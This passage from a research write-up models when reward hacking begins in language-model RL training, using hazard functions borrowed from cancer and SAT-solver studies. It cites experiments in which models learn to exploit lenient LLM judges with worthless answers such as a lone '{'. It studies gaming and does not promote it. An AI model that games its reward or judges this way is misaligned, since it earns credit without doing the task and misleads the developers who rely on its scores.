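If a run begins hacking as soon as one exploit earns a reward, its hazard is the discovery hazard from the keyword experiments, which is constant as long as the exploit's frequency does not change. A run that has been clean for 300 steps is then as likely to begin hacking at the next step as a new run.

If the search for exploits is memoryless, meaning that a run that hasn't yet hacked has the same chance of starting at every step, the time to onset varies widely. At a hazard of 1% per step, the mean and standard deviation are both about 100 steps, 5% of runs hack within five steps, and another 5% are still clean after 298. The repeated coding runs seem to vary less. The median of five runs would have a standard error of about 59% of its value under a memoryless search, but the estimate from Deng and colleagues' results was about 24%. Recording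 clean runs at their last step makes the spread look smaller, but probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

### A rising hazard from several stages

Some hacks may need several changes in a fixed order. For instance, a model might have to start writing its own test function before it can leave one empty. Suppose there are $k$ such changes, and each occurs at a small constant rate $u$ per step once the previous one is complete.

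*Profound synchrony of age-specific incidence rates and tumor suppression*, a study of cancer, gives a short derivation of the hazard. The study starts from the chance that one stage has occurred by time $t$, which is $1-e^{-ut}$, or about $ut$. The chance that $k-1$ stages have occurred is then about $(ut)^{k-1}$, and the last one follows at rate $u$. If the order matters, only one of the $(k-1)!$ possible orders counts, so

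$$h(t) \approx \frac{u^k\,t^{k-1}}{(k-1)!}.$$

*Cancer models, genomic instability and somatic cellular Darwinian evolution* gives the same formula with a separate rate for each stage. The hazard is constant with one stage, rises in a straight line from zero with two, and follows a parabola with three.

The model comes from *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis* (Armitage and Doll, 1954). Earlier researchers had noticed that cancer death rates between the ages of 25 and 74 rise with about the sixth power of age, so doubling the age multiplies the rate by about 64. In the formula, the exponent is one less than the number of stages, so a sixth power corresponds to seven stages.

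The power law holds only while $ut$ is small. That is a reasonable assumption for mutations that take decades, but a training run might pass through all its stages within a few hundred steps. With three stages at a rate of 0.02 per step, the power law gives a hazard of 4% at step 100, but the exact value is 0.8%. The exact hazard then levels off towards 2%, because most runs that are still clean late in training lack only the last stage. Between steps 100 and 300 it rises roughly as $t^{0.5}$, so adding one to the exponent to estimate the number of stages gives 1.5 instead of three.

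*The multistep pathogenic hypothesis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* argues that ALS incidence does not fit the multistep model. It also lists the model's other assumptions, including that the changes are irreversible and occur at constant rates. Training probably violates both. An AI model can unlearn a habit, and if an intermediate stage earns extra reward, training makes that stage more common, which speeds up the next one.

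### A delayed hazard from growth after discovery

Now suppose the search is memoryless, but the exploit needs another $a$ steps to grow from its first reward to half of all rollouts. Onset comes at $T = D + a$, where $D$ is the step of discovery, and the hazard is the discovery hazard shifted to the right:

$$h_T(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t \le a,\\ h_D(t-a) & t > a.\end{cases}$$

The hypothetical recipe in the opening section has this form, with no risk up to step 80 and a 4.9% risk afterwards. If $a$ varies between runs, the hazard rises gradually instead of jumping.

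The keyword experiments suggested that growth takes up most of the wait. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) provides better evidence, because its experiments controlled how often each exploit appeared at the start. Lyu, Zhao and Qin trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, using language models to judge the answers. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, like a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the Qwen model on correct solutions mixed with 14 such patterns, each making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They also measured how often each judge accepted each pattern.

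A pattern's *exposure* is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. It equals the pattern's frequency times the judge's acceptance rate times the 256 responses per step. Lyu and colleagues tested the model every 10 steps and dated onset to the first of two consecutive tests at which accepted wrong answers of one pattern had risen by at least 5 percentage points. Twelve of the 36 main runs reached onset within 300 steps. The pattern with the highest exposure reached it first in all twelve, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often did so in only six.

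Rewarded exploits were found almost immediately in these runs. The lowest exposure of any pattern that reached onset was 1.92, which gives an 85% chance of at least one rewarded exploit in the first step. Yet these patterns had between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before onset, compared with the one or so expected if a single reward were enough to start hacking.

Doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait, so the number of rewards needed before onset seems to be more stable than the number of steps. The large number of rewards before onset rules out a memoryless search. The halving alone would not have done so, because the average wait in a memoryless search is also inversely proportional to exposure.

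If onset required exactly 400 rewards, arriving independently at an average of two per step, it would come at step 200 on average, with a standard deviation of only 10 steps. Onset times in the coding runs varied far more, so chance must affect onset in some other way. One plausible explanation is that a few lucky early rewards make the exploit more common, which brings the next rewards sooner.

These results provide little evidence about exploits that are very rare at the start. Without the special fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses matched any of the 14 patterns. One unmodified run produced five matching responses in 300 steps and never reached onset. For such exploits, the search could still take up much of the time before onset.

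### A falling hazard from unequal runs

The hazard of a group can fall even if no run in it becomes safer. Suppose half of all runs are susceptible, with a constant hazard of 0.02 per step, and the other half are resistant, with a constant hazard of 0.001. The hazard of the whole group is the average over the runs still at risk,

$$h(t) = \pi(t)\,h_1 + \bigl(1-\pi(t)\bigr)\,h_2,$$

where $\pi(t)$ is the share of susceptible runs among them. For 1,000 runs:

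| Step | Susceptible runs at risk | Resistant runs at risk | Hazard of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 0.0105 |
| 100 | 68 | 453 | 0.0035 |
| 300 | 1 | 371 | 0.0011 |

The hazard falls to a tenth of its starting value because the susceptible runs hack early, so the runs that remain are mostly resistant. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives the same formula for mortality and works through many examples. In one, the rate at which released prisoners reoffend declines with time since release. A mixture of reformed and incorrigible people, each with a constant risk, would produce this decline even if nobody gradually reformed.

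Selection can also turn a rising hazard into one that rises and then falls. In another of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, 95% of a population face a steadily growing risk and 5% are immune. The group's hazard rises until immune members make up much of the remaining population, then falls. Divorce rates follow such a curve, and Vaupel and Yashin point out that this need not mean marriages are shakiest after a few years.

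Pooling recipes is the easiest way to get unequal runs. If half of the runs used a lower learning rate and so hack less readily, the pooled hazard will fall for that reason alone. Within one recipe, all runs start from the same model, so lasting differences have to develop during training. For example, early training in one run may happen to reinforce an honest habit that another run never learns.

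### Solvers whose search process is known

With language models, researchers have to guess the mechanism behind a hazard, but those who study randomized solvers for logic problems know the search procedure exactly and can repeat it thousands of times. One such problem, the *satisfiability problem*, is to determine whether a formula's variables can each be set to true or false so that the formula is true. A *stochastic local search* solver starts from a random assignment of true and false values and flips one variable at a time until the formula is true.

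Wörz and Lorenz (2021) studied how a solver's time to a solution varies across logically equivalent versions of one formula. They created 5,000 versions of each formula by adding random statements that follow from it, and solved each version 100 times with different seeds. The average number of flips per version closely followed a *lognormal* distribution, which means its logarithm is normally distributed. For the solver they tested most, a goodness-of-fit test rejected the lognormal for 5 of 230 formulas, fewer than the 11 or 12 expected by chance. The fit was worse for a second solver, with 7 rejections out of 55.

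The lognormal is *long-tailed*. For a long-tailed waiting time $X$ and any extra time $y$,

$$\frac{P(X > x+y)}{P(X > x)} \to 1 \quad\text{as } x \to \infty,$$

so a solver that has already searched for very long will almost certainly need at least $y$ more. The ratio equals $\exp\bigl(-\int_x^{x+y} h(s)\,ds\bigr)$. It approaches 1 if the hazard goes to zero, and it cannot do so if the hazard settles at any higher value. Wörz and Lorenz therefore treat a long tail and a vanishing hazard as equivalent, provided the hazard has a limit.

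Each data point is an average over 100 seeds, so the tail mostly reflects differences between versions of a formula. The mechanism is the same as the previous one, but with 5,000 levels of susceptibility instead of two.

Wörz and Lorenz also prove, under mild conditions, that restarting shortens the average wait whenever the distribution of waits is long-tailed. Eliazar and Reuveni (2020) explain why in *Tail-behavior roadmap for sharp restart*. Restarting every $\tau$ steps repeats the first $\tau$ steps of the hazard. If the hazard falls throughout, this replaces its low later values with higher early ones, which shortens the average wait for any $\tau$. If the hazard rises throughout, restarting lengthens the average wait, and if the hazard is constant, restarting has no effect on it.

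In the mixture of susceptible and resistant runs, the average wait for a hack is 525 steps. A run that is still clean after 100 steps will take another 879 steps to hack, on average. Starting a new run every 100 steps until a hack occurs would reduce the average total wait to 144 steps.

The timing of restarts matters when a hazard rises before it falls, as the lognormal's does. *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (Lorenz, 2017) shows that for a lognormal wait there is always some restart time that helps, but the gain is marginal unless the spread is large, and a badly chosen time can be worse than never restarting. The paper also shows that, for the long-tailed distributions it considers, a fixed delay at the start changes the best time to restart but does not remove the benefit.

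Another type of solver learns new clauses from its dead ends. In *Too much information*, Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz (2022) found that this solver's running times had several peaks and needed a mixture of distributions to describe them. Some formulas that originally took at most 95 minutes took more than ten days after the researchers added clauses the solver itself had learned. The researchers gave each run a random time limit and used the Kaplan-Meier estimate to account for runs that reached it. Random limits guarantee independent censoring and would be just as easy to set for training runs.

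### New seeds or further steps

A researcher who wants to know whether a training recipe can lead to hacking faces a similar choice. If one run has shown no hacking after 300 steps and the budget allows 400 more, they could extend that run or start four new seeds for 100 steps each.

| Assumed hazard | Chance of a hack if the run continues | Chance of at least one hack in four new runs |
|---|---|---|
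| Half the runs at 0.02, half at 0.001 | 33% | 93% |
| Constant 0.005 | 87% | 87% |
| 0 up to step 80, then 0.005 | 87% | 33% |

When a run has gone a long time without reward hacking, a researcher learns more from starting new seeds than from extending that run if runs differ in susceptibility. If every exploit needs 80 steps to develop, most of the new runs' steps carry no risk of hacking, and extending the old run is better. If the researcher doesn't know which applies, it seems sensible to split the compute between the two and run the new seeds well past the earliest plausible onset.

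The parallel with solvers is limited because a solver's user wants to find a solution as fast as possible, while a developer who wants a clean model hopes the run never finds an exploit. With a falling hazard, the run that is still clean at step 300 is therefore the one to keep. Running new seeds also gives information about the recipe, but not about whether this particular model would start hacking if its training continued.

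### Why one shape fits several accounts

Two different mechanisms can give almost the same curve. In one hypothetical training recipe, a hack needs three stages that take 60 steps each on average. In another, a memoryless search finds the hack after 100 steps on average, and the hack then takes exactly 80 more steps to grow. Mean onset is 180 steps in both recipes, and the standard deviations are 104 and 100 steps.

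| Still clean after step | Three stages | Search, then 80 steps of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 85% | 100% |
| 150 | 54% | 50% |
| 200 | 35% | 30% |
| 300 | 12% | 11% |

The largest gap is at step 80, when 15% of the staged runs have begun hacking and none of the others have. A 95% chance of seeing even one onset that early would require 19 staged runs. In practice growth times vary, so an early onset would not be conclusive.

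Cancer researchers ran into this problem soon after Armitage and Doll proposed the multi-stage model. The age curves had suggested six or seven stages, but the pair's 1957 paper, *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis in Relation to the Age Distribution*, proposed a theory of the same curves with only two. Two stages can produce a steep rise if, for example, the cells that have passed the first stage multiply. This is similar to an exploit that grows after discovery.

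A falling hazard is also hard to interpret, because it can occur even when runs do not differ in susceptibility. Vaupel and Yashin describe a machine with two parts that have different constant failure rates, which fails only when both parts have failed. Its hazard rises and then falls, even though all such machines are identical. The hazard of a hack with two requirements that can be met in either order would rise and fall in the same way.

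Even thousands of observations may not be enough to show how the hazard behaves in the tail. In *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms*, a longer version of their solver study, Lorenz and Wörz (2022) replaced the lognormal with the *Johnson SB* distribution, which has a maximum value. Its hazard becomes infinite near that maximum, while the lognormal's goes to zero. The fitted distributions were close to lognormal, so the two families describe the observed data almost equally well and differ only far beyond it. They also derived an approximate Johnson SB distribution from the rules of one solver, which is much safer than inferring a mechanism from the shape of a distribution.

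### Hazards that change with the recipe

Parts of the training recipe can change the shape of the hazard without changing how runs find exploits. For example, under a cosine schedule that lowers the learning rate to zero by step 400, the first 200 steps contain 82% of the total learning rate. If the hazard is proportional to the learning rate, it averages less than a quarter as much in the second 200 steps as in the first. The survival curve would then seem to show that runs without hacking had learned a stable honest policy, even though the schedule alone caused the drop.

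Problem difficulty can have a similar effect. All of Lyu and colleagues' onsets occurred on hard problems. On easy ones, some patterns had an exposure of up to 9.4 rewarded responses per step and still did not spread, although that adds up to about 2,800 rewards in 300 steps. As with hacks in the coding runs, an accepted exploit gains little when most honest answers to the same problem are also accepted. If the judge accepts an exploit with probability $f$ and the average response with probability $q$, the exploit's expected advantage is

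$$\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

For $f = 0.6$, this is 1.0 when the judge accepts 20% of responses, 0.41 at 40%, and zero at 60%. The hazard can therefore fall as the model gets better at the task during training, even though the loophole stays open. If the problems get harder, the hazard may rise.

Increasing the number of rollouts per step halfway through training would also make the hazard jump at that point, even if the search were memoryless.

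### Changing the clock

Replotting onset against another measure of progress can test such explanations. If search takes up most of the wait, survival curves for recipes with 16 and 64 rollouts per problem should roughly coincide when plotted against total rollouts. If growth takes up most of the wait and depends on the size of the updates, curves for different learning rates should coincide when plotted against the cumulative learning rate (the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far).

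A single curve is not enough for this test, because any recipe's hazard is constant when time is measured by its own cumulative hazard. The clock therefore has to be chosen in advance, and it has to make the hazards of several recipes agree. Plotting against rollouts instead of steps also does not change the shape of one recipe's curve if every step has the same number of rollouts.

Measuring time by the number of rewards received can explain why hacking began earlier than expected in Lyu and colleagues' later runs. In six runs with only two planted patterns, every onset fell inside the window the researchers had predicted, but at only 62% to 73% of the step at its centre. By then, the winning patterns had been rewarded 378 to 670 times, within the earlier range of 234 to 804. They had reached those counts faster than their starting exposure implied. This measure has limits too, since a reward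 on the easy problems changes the model much less.

### How many onsets a shape needs

The *Weibull distribution* is a convenient way to measure whether a hazard rises or falls. Its survival function and hazard are

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/a)^k}, \qquad h(t) = \frac{k}{a}\left(\frac{t}{a}\right)^{k-1}.$$

The scale $a$ stretches the time axis. The hazard falls over time if the shape $k$ is below 1, stays constant if $k$ is 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. If every run reaches onset, the relative standard error of an estimated $k$ is about $0.78/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of observed onsets.

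With six onsets, as in the worked example with ten runs, the standard error of the estimated shape $k$ is 32% of the estimate. An estimate of $k = 1$ would have a 95% interval from 0.54 to 1.87, so the data could not distinguish a constant hazard from a clearly rising one with $k = 1.8$. For an 80% chance of detecting that $k$ differs from 1 (80% power), a researcher needs about 10 onsets if $k$ is 2, 29 if it is 1.5, and 144 if it is 1.2.

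If 60% of runs hack, observing 29 onsets takes 48 runs. One of Deng and colleagues' larger coding runs took roughly 49 GPU-hours, so 48 runs of that size would take about 2,400 GPU-hours for one recipe. When most runs are censored because they end without hacking, the standard error approaches $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the number of onsets needed rises from 29 to about 48.

Comparing exploits with different exposures can give another estimate of $k$. If waits follow a Weibull distribution and are inversely proportional to exposure, the hazard is proportional to exposure raised to the power $k$. Lyu and colleagues estimate that each unit of log exposure multiplies the hazard by 10.5 (interval 5.1 to 58.8). If the logarithm is natural, $k$ is 2.4 (interval 1.6 to 4.1). If it is base 10, $k$ is 1.0, which means a constant hazard. Either way, the 33 runs behind the estimate share three starting models,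 and some of the patterns competed within the same run.

Even a precise estimate of $k$ would not identify the mechanism. Matching a Weibull distribution to the mean and standard deviation of each invented recipe above gives a shape of about 1.8 for the three stages and 1.9 for the search followed by growth, and telling those apart would take thousands of onsets.

### Experiments that separate the accounts

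Changing something in the training is a more efficient test, because the mechanisms then predict different results and not just slightly different curves.

| Experiment | Memoryless search | Several stages | Growth after discovery | Unequal runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as many rollouts per step | Wait in steps falls to about a quarter | The same, if every stage depends on sampling | Search shrinks to a quarter, growth by less | Hazard may rise in both groups but still falls over time |
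| Several continuations of a clean checkpoint | Hack as readily as new runs | Hack sooner than new runs | Hack at similar steps if the exploit was already growing | Agree within a parent run, differ between parents |
| Exploit planted at a known rate | Onset almost at once if the rate is high | Fewer stages left, so the hazard starts higher | Search disappears, growth remains | Falling hazard disappears if runs differed only in how often they produced the exploit |
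| First rewarded exploit recorded | Nearly coincides with onset | Comes only after the earlier stages | Comes well before onset | Comes early in some runs and very late in others |

Suppose an exploit appears in 0.01% of rollouts and onset takes 100 steps, 40 for the search and 60 for growth. Going from 256 to 1,024 rollouts per step shortens the search to about 10 steps. The estimate for the coding runs suggested that a fourfold larger group roughly doubles the push towards a rare hack, so growth might take 30 steps, for a total of 40. If the entire wait were search, it would fall to about 25 steps. Changing the number of rollouts cannot distinguish a single search from several stages that all depend on sampling, because the wait falls to a quarter in both cases.

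To branch from a checkpoint, the researcher saves the complete state of a clean run, including the optimiser and the position in the data, and continues it several times with different random seeds for later rollouts. In the mixture of susceptible and resistant runs, 87% of continuations from a susceptible parent would hack within the next 100 steps, compared with 10% from a resistant one. With ten continuations per parent, the two kinds of parent would be easy to tell apart.

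The researcher needs fewer parents if the checkpoint is earlier. At step 100, only 13% of the clean runs are susceptible, so the researcher would need 22 parents for a 95% chance of including at least one susceptible run. At step 20, 41% are susceptible, and six parents are enough for the same chance. Ten continuations of 100 steps from each of six parents take 6,000 steps, as many as 15 full runs of 400 steps.

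Continuations of one parent run can also resemble each other because they share the stages the parent has completed. Comparing continuations from early and late checkpoints distinguishes this explanation from differences in susceptibility between runs. If hacking requires stages, clean runs get closer to it over time, so continuations from step 200 should hack sooner than those from step 20. If runs differ in susceptibility, those still clean at step 200 are mostly resistant, so their continuations should hack later.

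Planting an exploit lets the researcher start a run with the search, or some of the stages, already complete. Retinoblastoma, a childhood cancer of the eye, provides a natural version of this experiment because children with the hereditary form are born with one of the necessary mutations. The review *Cancer Evolution* describes how researchers compared the hereditary and sporadic forms and concluded that two mutations are needed, which would have been hard to infer from the shape of one incidence curve.

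Lyu and colleagues' planted patterns are the closest equivalent for reward hacking. Their results count against a pure search, because hundreds of rewards preceded each onset, and also against growth over a fixed number of steps, because higher exposure shortened the time to onset. In two repeated runs, they changed the reward to reject the original winning pattern, and the first onset came only 10 and 20 steps later, with a different pattern. When several exploits are available, the hazard of a run combines the risks from all of them, and removing one exploit may barely change it.

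Recording when each run first produces a rewarded exploit needs no extra training if the rollouts are saved. It separates discovery from growth and makes clean runs more informative. For example, a run that produced its first rewarded exploit at step 30 and a run that never produced one have the same censored onset if both are still clean at step 400. But the first run shows that the exploit failed to spread for 370 steps, while the second shows only that an exploit was hard to find.
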